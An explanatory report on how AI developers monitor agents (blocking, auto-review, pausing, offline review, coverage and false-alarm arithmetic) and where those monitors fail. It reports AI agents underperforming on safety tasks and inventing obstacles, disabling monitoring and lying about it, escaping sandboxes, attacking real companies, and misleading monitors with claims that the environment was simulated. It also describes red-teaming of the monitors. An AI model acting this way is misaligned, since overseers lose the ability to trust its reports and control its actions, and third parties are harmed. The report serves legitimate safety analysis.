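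Training needs a different version of the classifier. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. If a flag ends the run and the model loses its reward, the model learns to avoid flags, either by behaving well or by getting better at hiding risky actions. Anthropic says it modified its training classifier so that the model has no incentive to evade it. Removing that incentive completely is difficult, because even if a developer left flagged runs out of training, the model would still earn rewards for harmful runs that the classifier missed.

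Most suspicious-looking calls in everyday programming have an innocent explanation, so coding agents use a gentler form of blocking than ending the task at the first flag. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes the version that OpenAI released for Codex in April. In its default mode, Codex may read files, edit files inside a specified folder and run commands within a sandbox. Anything beyond those limits, even a routine network request, used to need the user's approval. With Auto-review, a separate agent approves or denies the request.

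OpenAI illustrates the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from its internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Auto-review checked the other 720, approving 713 and denying seven. After four of the denials, Codex continued with what OpenAI calls a safer alternative, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720. At one action every five seconds, that is a question about every 70 seconds, compared with one about every four and a half hours under Auto-review. Trębacz and colleagues note that the exact ratios depend on the task and the sandbox settings. The snapshot also does not show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes.

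Fewer interruptions can make users safer as well as faster. Trębacz and colleagues argue that frustrated users switch to Full Access mode, in which the environment enforces no rules. An imperfect check that users leave on may therefore prevent more harm than a stricter one they turn off. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI requires Auto-review for all internal use of Codex. This requirement partly makes up for the missing human alerts on that traffic.

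Auto mode is the corresponding feature in Anthropic's Claude Code. Codex has a model review actions that would cross the sandbox boundary, whereas auto mode, at least as Anthropic first described it, selects actions for review by their kind and exempts file reads and project edits. In both systems, simple rules handle most actions and a model judges only the rest.

The command to delete branches on a shared server goes to the classifier because it is neither a file read nor a project edit. The classifier can compare the user's words, "clean up old branches", with the command, which would remove every branch matching a pattern. It does not see the agent's argument that nobody has used those branches for six months, because auto mode hides the agent's prose from it. It has to decide whether the user's request covers branches that may belong to colleagues. The cautious answer is no, because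 a wrong approval could delete a colleague's unfinished work, while a wrong refusal would delay the programmer by a minute or so.

Anthropic applies either auto-mode classifiers or sandboxing to its most autonomous internal agents. It also automatically reviews changes to its infrastructure code before they are merged into the shared code. Changes are easy to block at this stage because they have no effect until someone accepts them, which leaves time for a slow, careful check. Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, so an agent there needs specific permission to send data out, even if a monitor doesn't flag the request.

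### Pausing to ask the user

Some problems show up only over many steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained for very long tasks and tried out internally on a small scale. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured, and the company suspended access to it. One cause was that its models became worse at remembering instructions as a session went on. If a user tells an agent at the start not to touch a certain folder, the agent may forget this after several hours and make an edit there that would look ordinary to a reviewer that saw only the edit.

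OpenAI restored limited access after retraining the model to retain instructions and adding a monitor that reads the whole session so far. According to OpenAI, when the monitor finds signs that the agent is bypassing one of the user's restrictions or a safety boundary, it can pause the session and alert the user. The user reviews what happened and can let the agent continue if it was a false alarm.

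When the monitor is wrong, pausing a session does less harm than terminating it, because the work is kept. Pausing also leaves the decision to the person who knows best what the instruction meant. But a session that pauses at midnight may wait until morning, and users who get many such questions may start approving them out of habit, as they did with permission requests. Pausing requires someone to answer, so it suits a programmer at a desk much better than an unattended test with thousands of runs.

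### Reviewing the record afterwards

Before the summer, developers normally monitored their internal agents by reviewing sessions afterwards. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the system that OpenAI was using in March. A model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read each session after it had ended, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, looked for behaviour that conflicted with the user's intent or internal rules, and sent suspicious cases to people. The layered system that OpenAI described in October makes similar checks while the agent is still working.

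Anthropic still relies heavily on this method for its internal agents. Diario TI reports that an automated system reviews transcripts of internal use after the fact, and that the monitors are weaker models than the ones they check. Weaker models are cheaper to run but may not understand what a stronger one is doing. A separate monitor searches training data for cheating. Anthropic reports that it does not train its models against that monitor, presumably to keep them from learning to fool it. After the July incidents, Anthropic extended its offline monitoring to most other internal uses of agents built on its frontier models. METR found in its October review that people may still take days to follow up on a flag.

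In one recent case, a Claude model sent a false report to the police in Philadelphia on July 18, and Anthropic didn't discover it until September 28, more than ten weeks later. By then, it was too late to undo the report or recover any time the police had spent on it, but Anthropic could still prevent a repetition. In October, it announced that it had cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

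Google DeepMind has described reviewing agents' actions both afterward and live. In June, it published a plan that treats agents as potential insider threats, like employees who might abuse their access. DeepMind reports that a prototype reviewed about a million coding-agent tasks after the fact, and that it used this experience to build a live monitor for an agent called Gemini Spark. Most of the flagged events were misunderstandings or excessive eagerness, with no hostile intent. A DeepMind security executive told Fortune that parts of the plan were already in use, but Diario TI notes that the company does not specify which, so it is hard to tell whether the live monitor can hold an action or only report it.

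Reviewing actions after they happen has uses that blocking cannot replace. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company tracks how the number of flags changes between training steps during reinforcement learning, and uses the trend to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause a training run. A rise from two flags per thousand runs to six could be an early sign that training is teaching the model something bad, even if no single run looks serious enough to stop. OpenAI also notes that blocking limits what researchers can learn about how a model would act if it were not blocked.

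### How the methods compare

| Method | Examples | Delay | Interruption | Harm it can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block before the call runs | Anthropic's live classifier and auto mode; OpenAI's Auto-review | Each checked call waits for a verdict | Little, unless the verdict is wrong | The flagged action itself |
| Pause and ask | Manual approval; OpenAI's monitor for long sessions | Lasts until the user answers | High, because work stops in the meantime | The flagged action if the pause comes first; otherwise only later steps |
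| Review during the run, then stop | OpenAI's four layers with Control Room | Minutes to detect, then up to 35 seconds | None until a stop order | Further actions by the agent |
| Review afterwards | Anthropic's offline monitoring; OpenAI's system of March 2026 | Days to months in known cases | None | Repetitions, and damage that someone can still undo |

Blocking prevents the most harm, but developers don't use it for every action, partly because each check takes time. If a check took two seconds, checking all 10,000 actions in OpenAI's snapshot would add about five and a half hours of waiting, whereas checking only the 720 that left the sandbox would add 24 minutes. Developers could use a faster, simpler check for every call, but it would probably make more mistakes. A false alarm from a blocking system disrupts somebody's work, while one in a later review takes only the reviewer's time.

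Blocking also has to rely on what is known at the time. When the agent in the example logs in with the stray password, a blocking classifier has perhaps a few seconds to decide, using only the transcript up to that point. An investigator 20 minutes later can see what the agent did with the access, look up the purpose of the evaluation and read the server's logs. The investigator is more likely to judge the login correctly, but is too late to prevent it.

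Developers can avoid part of this conflict by choosing a method based on how easily they can undo the action. They can wait an hour to review a project edit, but not an upload like the one to PyPI. A monitor as fast as OpenAI's was in September might have caught that upload while the package was still online, and a person could have requested its removal, but some of the 15 installations would probably still have happened.

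The choice of controls also depends on where the model is used. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, emphasizes containment in sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when employees use the model, and protection against both misuse and misalignment once customers have it. An agent in a training run rarely needs the open internet, so a developer can isolate it and monitor for breaches. A customer's agent often needs access to real accounts and websites to be useful, so the developer has to rely more on checks that can block individual actions.

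## How much of what agents do is monitored?

In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that it monitors its frontier models in "all internal deployments that use tools". Anthropic had announced in August that it was extending its monitoring to most of its own internal agents. Neither statement includes a percentage. Coverage is the share of some kind of agent activity that a monitor reads, so a percentage would tell readers little unless they also knew which activity was counted.

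### One system, several coverage figures

Correct figures for how much is monitored can differ widely, depending on what is counted. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, Auto-review checked 720, which is 7.2% of all actions but 100% of the requests to leave the sandbox. If the company also ran a second coding agent that did the same amount of work without Auto-review, the system would cover half of the company's coding agents and 3.6% of their actions.

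Counting runs distorts the measurement in a different way, because runs vary widely in length. Suppose a tester does 99 runs of six minutes each and one of 34 hours, as long as the worst run at AISI. A monitor that reads only the short runs covers 99% of runs but less than a quarter of the working time. It also misses the run in which an agent had by far the most opportunity to do damage.

A coverage figure also doesn't show how thoroughly the activity is checked. Where OpenAI screens activity with probes first, a language model reads only what the probes flag, plus the random 5% sample that NDTV Profit describes. If the probes flag 2%, the language model reads about 7% of the activity. OpenAI could truthfully say it monitors all of it, even though the only check on the other 93% is a score computed from the agent's activations.

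### OpenAI's claims, March to November 2026

The after-the-fact review that Tarre described in March covered OpenAI's internal coding agents, not tests such as ExploitGym.

Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, estimated that in July about 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal agents using models of GPT-5.5's level or higher was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* explains that the estimate describes the monitoring system on or before July 21 and that OpenAI was already expanding the system, so the estimate is out of date. It is also closer to an upper limit on what the monitor read, since an agent could delay review of eligible traffic by never handing back control.

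The range is also wide. The researchers could only narrow the ineligible share of traffic to between 6% and 25%, even though they could consult OpenAI's internal code, its documentation and some of its technical staff. A reader who has only the company's public statements can't estimate it more precisely.

In August, OpenAI began to base monitoring coverage on a model's capability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI made monitoring mandatory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. After OpenAI decided on August 7 that Astra might have critical hacking capabilities, it extended the requirement to everything Astra does with tools. The advantage of such a rule over a list of monitored products is that it covers any new product built on Astra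 from the first day.

OpenAI gave a more detailed breakdown on October 29. For models at least as capable as Astra, it monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment in which the model can use tools. For other models that it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, it monitors most workloads. It also monitors all internal Codex traffic. BusinessToday shortens this to "all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations", which omits that OpenAI monitors only most workloads for the second group. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack on Hugging Face, is presumably in that group. The August rule already covers Sol's training and evaluations with tools, so any gap in monitoring it is probably in other kinds of work.

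The November statement is broader but less precise. Besides the claim about internal deployments, OpenAI wrote that it monitors frontier models in most internal and external deployment settings. Most settings may not mean most traffic, because one setting may carry a thousand times as much as another. The same post uses "internal deployment" to mean employees' practical use of the models and treats research separately. ExploitGym was research, so the November claim about "all" internal deployments doesn't cover the kind of run that went wrong in July, although the October rules do.

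Together, OpenAI's October and November statements describe nearly complete coverage of its strongest models inside the company. OpenAI promises less for its weaker models and its customers' agents. These are the company's own claims, and the outside estimate from July is too old to confirm them.

### Anthropic's claims, February to August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, is the first of its periodic assessments of catastrophic risks from its models under its current safety policy. It lists automatic offline monitoring of Claude Code use and monitoring of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, among the company's safeguards. Each of these covers only one way of working. But Claude Opus 4.6, the model Anthropic used most internally at the time, also generated data and worked on model training and security, sometimes without a human operator.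 Even complete monitoring of Claude Code would not show how much of that other work anyone checked.

The next Risk Report came out in August but covers events only up to July 15, as the blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic discovered the first intrusions from its hacking exercises more than a week after that date. According to the blog ai.rud.is (2026), the report acknowledges that offline monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters.

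In one incident from the same report, outdated instructions caused an agent to start sub-agents (agents that work on parts of its task) with their permission checks turned off. The monitoring system didn't cover the sub-agents either. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, which is how Anthropic learned about the sub-agents. Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but ai.rud.is notes that the company can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record. Anthropic has since added blocking controls that it thinks would very likely have prevented the agent from bypassing the permission checks.

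On August 31, Anthropic announced that it had expanded offline monitoring to "most other forms of internal frontier agentic usage". "Most" leaves out an unspecified part of this usage, "internal" excludes outside testers, and "frontier" probably excludes older models.

The same post also says that Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations, including in real time, and had otherwise reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. It does not give the size of that sample, which largely determines what the reviews could have found.

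### What a sample can find

Suppose a reviewer picks a share s of all runs at random, and k of the runs have gone wrong. The chance that the reviewer misses any particular bad run is 1 − s. The chance of missing all of them is that number multiplied by itself k times, so the chance of reviewing at least one is:

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

A reviewer who samples 10% of runs has a 10% chance of reviewing a single bad run. If there are four bad runs, the chance of reviewing at least one is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

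| Share of runs reviewed | One bad run | Four bad runs | Twenty bad runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 19% | 64% |
| 10% | 10% | 34% | 88% |
| 25% | 25% | 68% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 94% | Over 99.9% |

A small sample can therefore reveal a common problem but will often miss a rare one. Anthropic's first search of 141,006 runs found six that had led to intrusions. A 10% sample would have required reviewing about 14,100 runs, with a 53% chance of including none of the six. If there were four bad runs, a tester would have to review about 44% of all runs to have a 90% chance of seeing at least one.

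The formula is optimistic because it assumes that the reviewer picks runs one at a time. A reviewer might find it easier to pick whole exercises and read every run in them. Bad runs tend to cluster, as when Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four runs. If all the bad runs belong to one exercise and the reviewer picks 10% of exercises, the chance of seeing any bad runs falls to 10%.

The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise every bad run they read. If they recognise only 80%, they will find at least one of four bad runs in a 10% sample about 28% of the time.

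### How gaps arise

A reviewer can sample only from the runs on a list, and several of the gaps in 2026 involved activity missing from that list. Anthropic's first search left out the January intrusion because it covered only runs the company thought could have reached the internet. This is a general problem with configuration errors. If the records wrongly describe a test as offline, it drops out of the risky category, and a developer can report 100% coverage of that category while missing the runs it most needed to review.

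Monitoring can also fall behind as a company grows. Anthropic describes this happening with its reviews of the environments it uses to train models. By spring 2026, it was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems that included cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration. These reviews covered environments rather than agents' actions, but monitoring of actions could fall behind too, wherever teams can launch agents faster than others can connect them to a monitor. Anthropic says its internal use of autonomous agents had also grown to a scale its traditional monitoring was not built for.

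Test environments outside the company create a monitoring gap that internal growth does not explain. The July intrusions took place in Irregular's environment, where nobody was watching live, so they could have been missed even if the developer's monitors covered every product and employee. Those runs would not have changed a figure for internal use.

The largest known gap of this kind involved chatbots. Anthropic uses classifiers to block conversations that could help someone make a biological weapon, and it first deployed models with this protection in May 2025. It also pays people to chat with its models and give feedback. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on any of these chats until April 2026. By then, about 50,000 people had generated around 133 million exchanges.

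Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic acknowledges that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

The 133 million unfiltered exchanges came from chats, not agent actions, so they don't belong in any figure for agent monitoring. There could have been far fewer conversations, about 13 million if each had ten exchanges. The number also doesn't measure how much dangerous help anyone received.

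The case still shows how a gap in monitoring can persist. The contractors reached the models through a route that the classifiers didn't cover. Even if the classifiers ran on every conversation in Anthropic's public products throughout those eleven months, a coverage figure for those products would not have revealed the gap.

Developers can avoid some of these gaps by attaching the monitor to the model. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's activation classifiers inspect every token the model produces. An agent can't act without producing tokens, so a check there can cover a new product or a forgotten feedback platform by default. A team would need an exemption to avoid it. This works less well for outside tests, where the network traffic leaves from the tester's machines.

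### What wide monitoring costs

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the inference it monitors (running a model to produce output). Help Net Security reports that the figure varies between training and evaluation workloads. eWeek also gives 20% relative to the monitored workloads, but then mistakenly describes it as "a fifth of an advanced computing cluster", which would be a share of the whole cluster.

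At 20 units of monitoring for every 100 units of agent work, monitoring agents that use 30% of a cluster's computing would take another 6% of the cluster. Even if the cluster ran only agents and their monitors, the monitors would use about 17% of the total. The expense is still large for a company that spends billions on computing. According to eWeek, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company would not pass it directly to customers.

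The 20% applies to OpenAI's layered system, in which expensive checks read only a small part of the activity. A developer that had its best model read every transcript in full would probably spend much more, while one that relied on probes alone would spend much less. The figure therefore doesn't transfer easily to another company, or to an outside tester with a few machines.

Staff time may be a tighter limit than computing. Under OpenAI's August rules, staff who receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Suppose a company monitors a million sessions a day and one in 1,000 sets off such a false alarm. If each takes the full half hour, the 1,000 alerts need 500 hours of work a day, or about 63 people on eight-hour shifts. Monitoring only the riskiest 10% of sessions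 would cut that to about six people at the same false alarm rate, but risky sessions probably set off more false alarms, so the actual reduction would be smaller.

### Everything, or only the riskiest actions?

These costs are the main argument for concentrating monitoring on risky actions. Most of what an agent does is harmless, and the time spent checking it could be spent examining a suspicious login more closely. Anthropic's searches provide some evidence that this works. The first found three of the four known incidents in 141,006 runs, and the second found no others as serious in about 481 million transcripts. If each run counts as one transcript, three quarters of the known incidents were in about 0.03% of the records.

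The fourth incident, which the first search left out, supports monitoring every action. A list of risky actions is based on what people expect to go wrong, and an agent looking for a way around an obstacle may well do something they did not expect. An agent that wants to avoid detection could also use the actions the monitor skips, if it can work out which they are.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 runs, can review 10,000 of them, and has classified 10,000 as risky. Four runs have gone wrong. A random sample of 10,000 from all the runs has a 34% chance of including at least one of the four, whether or not they were classified as risky. Reviewing the whole risky group would include all four if they are all in that group, but none if they are all outside it.

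The developer could compromise by using 9,000 reviews on the risky runs and 1,000 on the rest. If there were four bad runs, it would almost certainly see at least one if all four were in the risky group, but would have only about a 4% chance if they were all among the rest. A small random sample is weak protection against a rare problem that nobody anticipated. Checking every run with a method that takes little compute, such as a probe, would be better if the method can recognise unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, which OpenAI is still trying to establish.

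The failures in 2026 suggest that a developer would probably gain more by finding the settings that have no monitor than by raising coverage from 90% to 100% in a setting that already has one. ExploitGym, Irregular's exercises, AISI's test and Anthropic's sub-agents all lacked a suitable monitor. None of these cases involved a working monitor that skipped a dangerous action because it had classed that action as safe. This evidence is somewhat biased, though, because a harmful action that a monitor skipped might have gone unnoticed.

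A developer can also record everything and read only part of it. Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts in August because it had kept them, but it could not establish what its sub-agent had intended because it had no record. Storing a transcript costs much less than having a model read it, and the developer can go back to stored transcripts when a new kind of problem appears. Recording everything is easiest for a company's own agents, since some customers have contracts that prevent the developer from storing their data.

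## How reliable are the monitors?

Even complete coverage is of little use if the monitor doesn't flag the harmful actions it reads. A monitor's detection rate is the share of harmful actions or runs that it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless ones that it flags. Judging a monitor requires both rates, since one that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. Much of the evidence comes from replays of the 2026 incidents, which can measure only the detection rate because every replayed run was harmful.

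### What Anthropic's monitors would have caught

Anthropic tested its monitors on transcripts of three of its four incidents, leaving out the January one. The monitors read what the models had written and done, and Anthropic counted how many actions each monitor would have flagged or blocked. For auto mode, the blocking system in Claude Code, researchers also restarted the models from some of the blocked actions to see what they would do next.

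The live classifier that Anthropic built for its test environments after July caught the behaviour reliably. This is the most relevant result for future tests, but also the least surprising, because Anthropic built the classifier with these incidents in mind. Three incidents are also a very small sample, since a monitor that catches only half of such incidents would catch all three one time in eight. Escape attempts that the classifier's designers had never seen would be a much better test.

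Anthropic's other monitors had more mixed results. Anthropic did not build the cyber classifiers or auto mode for this kind of failure, but it intends the offline monitor to catch unusually reckless actions like these.

| Incident | Public model's cyber classifiers | Auto mode | Offline monitor that reads reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 publishes a malicious package | Blocked | Denied 66% of actions | Missed; flagged about 1% of actions |
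| Opus 4.7 attacks a real company | Blocked | Denied 55% of actions | Caught; flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Research model breaks into a company's application | Blocked | Denied 7% of actions | Caught, but only because the model wrote about the harm |

The cyber classifiers have a perfect score here, but they would have stopped a well-behaved agent too. They are meant to stop users of public models such as Claude Fable 5 from getting help with hacking. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, while reading the instructions, because the instructions described a hacking exercise. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, the classifiers still flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript, including many from before the model reached the internet. Because they also flag permitted hacking, Anthropic doesn't use them in hacking evaluations. The result suggests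 that a member of the public would struggle to carry out such an attack with Fable 5, but it doesn't show that the classifiers can tell a permitted target from a real company.

Anthropic judges that auto mode would have stopped two of the three incidents. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent sees the reason and can try something else, so the outcome depends partly on how the agent responds. In Anthropic's experiments, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company after a block. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again, but Anthropic ran too few experiments to say how often Mythos 5 would eventually have succeeded.

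The research model rarely continued its attack after a block, but auto mode blocked only 7% of its actions, so the first block might have come too late. If the blocks were spread evenly, the model would have completed about 13 actions on average before the first one. Anthropic suggests that auto mode blocked so few actions because the attack looked too much like an ordinary hacking exercise, which auto mode is instructed to allow.

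Auto mode also asks the user for a decision after three denials in a row, and Anthropic thinks this makes it unlikely that an agent could carry out such an attack without the user's knowledge. That seems right for Mythos 5. If each denial were independent, three in a row would take about seven actions on average at Mythos 5's 66% denial rate, and about 3,000 at the research model's 7%. Denials probably cluster, which would shorten the wait, but the user is still a much weaker safeguard for the research model.

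The offline monitor consists of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which reads the transcript, and a second filter. The monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted Mythos 5's repeated claims that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the flag rate rose from about 1% to about 50%.

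The research model's case suggests that monitors should still read reasoning, because the monitor flagged only the passages in which the model noticed and described the harm it had done, and the tool calls alone did not trigger it. A developer could run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either run raises a flag. That would have caught all three incidents, but it would roughly double the cost and could nearly double the number of false alarms. Anthropic has instead added another offline classifier with instructions aimed at incidents like these, and plans to make its existing monitor harder to mislead.

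### OpenAI's replay and its findings in real use

OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident through its current monitors. BusinessToday reports that the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this test itself, and nobody has published an independent check of it. Like Anthropic, OpenAI was testing monitors that it had expanded after the incident.

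Thirty hours is plenty of time to stop a run if somebody acts on the alert. But OpenAI also had early alerts in June and July, and they did not stop the agents. An alert that waited for office hours could use up the whole margin, since Friday evening to Monday morning is about 60 hours.

The escape that OpenAI's monitors caught in September is better evidence in one respect, because it happened in a live training run and nobody had prepared the monitors for that agent. But one detected escape can't show how many others the monitors missed.

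OpenAI also tests its monitors on simulated attacks and audits its current internal traffic. Some serious failures may be too rare to turn up in ordinary traffic, so OpenAI has AI agents try to provoke them. These auditors change a task or its environment, observe how the model responds, and adapt their next attempt. They have found models that used other people's credentials, removed validation checks that blocked them, and tried to cross sandbox boundaries to recover lost data. Some models also made up replacement records without telling the user. Once an auditor has provoked a failure, OpenAI can check whether its monitors detect it.

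Provoking failures produces many more test cases than waiting for accidents, but models may behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI found that models which often think about what a test is meant to detect respected warnings more in real use than in comparable test cases. A monitor that does well on provoked failures could therefore still struggle with those that occur in normal work, which may look different.

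Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* describes two cases, disclosed by OpenAI in October, in which agents weakened the monitoring during ordinary internal work. In one, a user told a GPT-6.1 Sol agent not to send any messages about a task, and the agent switched off automatic alerts to the security team. In the other, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed the monitoring from a program it was moving, then falsely told the user that it had not.

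A misread instruction could explain why the agent disabled the alerts, but the false statement is harder to explain that way. Whatever the reason, a detection rate that OpenAI measures with the monitor running does not apply to a session in which the agent has turned the monitor off. OpenAI says it is making its monitoring harder to disable and studying whether its agents tend to evade monitoring.

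Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts from its recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. In evaluations that used its sandbox tools, it found no agent that had broken out of the sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find configuration errors that models had used, but none led to a break-in elsewhere. The finding of no break-outs depends on the monitors' ability to recognise one.

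The sampling rate can matter more than the quality of the monitor. For part of its traffic, Anthropic reviewed only a 0.2% sample, and according to Diario TI the hacking-exercise incidents fell within that part. The four incidents involved seven runs, so even a monitor that never made a mistake would have had about a 1.4% chance of reading at least one of the runs.

Outsiders have also tried to defeat the monitors. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise that found several new vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI was using in July. Diario TI reports that METR, after reviewing Anthropic's August risk report, concluded that the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards. If so, the same monitors will provide less protection as models become more capable.

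### Why rare harm produces so many false alarms

Suppose a company's agents take one million actions, of which ten are harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and 0.5% of the harmless ones. (These rates are invented to make the arithmetic easy.) The monitor raises nine correct alerts and about 5,000 false ones. It classifies more than 99% of all actions correctly, but only about one alert in 560 is for a harmful action.

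This happens because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by almost 100,000 to one. If p is the share of actions that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then:

share of alerts that are real = p·d ÷ (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

Better detection hardly improves the share of alerts that are real. Raising the detection rate d from 90% to 100% adds one true alert, while cutting the false alarm rate f from 0.5% to 0.05% removes about 4,500 of the 5,000 false ones. For half of all alerts to be real, f would have to fall to about 0.0009%, or one false alert per roughly 111,000 harmless actions.

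A single monitor is unlikely to be that accurate, so developers add a second check. Suppose the second check keeps 90% of the true alerts and only 1% of the false ones. About eight true alerts and 50 false ones remain, so roughly one alert in seven is true. At five minutes per alert, a person could read them in about five hours, compared with more than 400 hours for the original alerts.

| Stage | True alerts | False alerts | Harmful actions detected |
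|---|---|---|---|
| After the first monitor | 9 | About 5,000 | 90% |
| After the second check | About 8 | About 50 | 81% |

However, the second check also wrongly dismisses about one of the nine true alerts, so overall detection falls from 90% to 81%. The lower detection rate is well worth accepting if nobody could have read the extra alerts anyway. Suppose the staff have time to read only 500 alerts. Without the second check, they would read a tenth of the alerts and expect to find about one harmful action. With it, they would read all the remaining alerts and expect to find about eight.

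Large numbers of false alarms can also make people careless about the true ones. Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed some correct flags on its training environments, and the company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts for unauthorised internet access is a real example of the problem. The search eventually identified four incidents, but its first scan flagged roughly 2.3 million transcripts per incident, far more than any team of people could have read.

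False alarms are a bigger problem for a live monitor that ends a run at its first flag. With a false alarm rate of 0.5% per action and independent errors, a harmless run of 1,000 actions would have a 99.3% chance of ending by mistake. Reducing that chance to about 1% would require a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 harmless actions. Such a monitor can be much more accurate if it looks for a narrow set of events, such as an unexpected internet connection, instead of everything that seems suspicious, but it then misses other kinds of harm.

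Counting by action also makes some monitors look worse than they are. An agent that attacks a company usually takes many harmful actions, and a monitor may need to flag only one of them. If a monitor has a 50% chance of flagging each harmful action, independent of the others, it has a 94% chance of flagging at least one out of four. But the errors may not be independent. When Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that nothing was real, the same false claim misled the monitor at each step, so a longer run did little to improve the monitor's chance of flagging a harmful action.

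### Why written reasoning helps, and how it can mislead

Monitorability is OpenAI's term for how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that intends to cheat is more monitorable if it writes this in its chain of thought. OpenAI evaluates monitorability during training and again before it deploys a model.

A model's written reasoning is useful to a monitor partly because it helps the model solve difficult problems. A model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, so it helps to write down intermediate steps and build on them. A monitor can read those steps. If an agent needs a long plan to get around a safeguard, some of that plan will probably appear in the text before the agent acts.

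In March 2025, OpenAI gave an early demonstration in which GPT-4o read the reasoning of more advanced models while they worked on coding tasks (BGR, *Frontier AI like o3-mini can cheat to achieve goals and then lie*). Some of those models wrote phrases such as "Let's hack" before they cheated. Although GPT-4o was weaker, it could recognise such an admission without understanding every detail of the code.

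An agent's reasoning can also reveal its intent. An agent that opens a settings folder might be looking for a configuration error or for a password to steal, and the tool call would be the same.

But the reasoning is text that the model produces, and it can be incomplete or wrong. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from its incident, the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the incident, Mythos 5 clearly treated the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It described the outputs as part of a simulation in 72% of cases and didn't address whether they were real in the remaining 27%. A monitor that relied on this reasoning would have badly misjudged the evidence.

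Mythos 5 was also more open about possible harm when told that the operators wouldn't read its answer. When researchers paused the transcript and asked about possible real-world harm, it acknowledged some in 13% of its answers. This rose to 27% when they described the answer as a private note. Anthropic calls the effect modest, and even the higher figure is low. The result is still a bad sign for monitoring, because a monitor is the kind of reader the model was less open with.

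Anthropic also examined the model's internal activations, using tools that translate them into words. In 234 actions, Mythos 5 explicitly referred to its environment as simulated. In 44 of these (19%), the tools picked up a signal that the environment was real, although the nearby text expressed no doubt. The tools sometimes produce false descriptions, so Anthropic treats this result as weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully match its internal state.

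Mythos 5 may have been mistaken rather than lying. Either can produce the same reassuring sentence, so a monitor has to compare the model's reasoning with the tool results whether or not there are signs of dishonesty.

A model's reasoning can also contain too little evidence for monitors to detect a problem, as OpenAI found with GPT-6 Astra. The blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's account in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Researchers noticed that on safety and alignment tasks, Astra added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. In most of these sessions, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

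To measure the effect, OpenAI gave Astra matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as work on making models more capable, and scored the results against a hidden checklist. Astra completed about 10% of the checklist items when the task was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities work. OpenAI did not see this behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol.

It is unclear why Astra underperformed. Marcus Williams, whom thezvi also quotes, says there is no evidence that this was strategic. He thinks a simpler explanation is that Astra finds these tasks dubious but doesn't want to refuse openly. Telling the model to be careful made the gap 50% larger, which fits that explanation fairly well.

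These sessions contain little that a monitor for dangerous actions could detect, whatever the model's motive. Capable agents also abandon good solutions and misdiagnose obstacles by accident, so a single poor result is almost no evidence that the model underperformed on purpose. OpenAI could see the pattern clearly only by comparing many matched tasks. The reasoning sometimes contained a brief ethical doubt before the model underperformed, but a monitor that flagged every such doubt would probably raise many false alarms.

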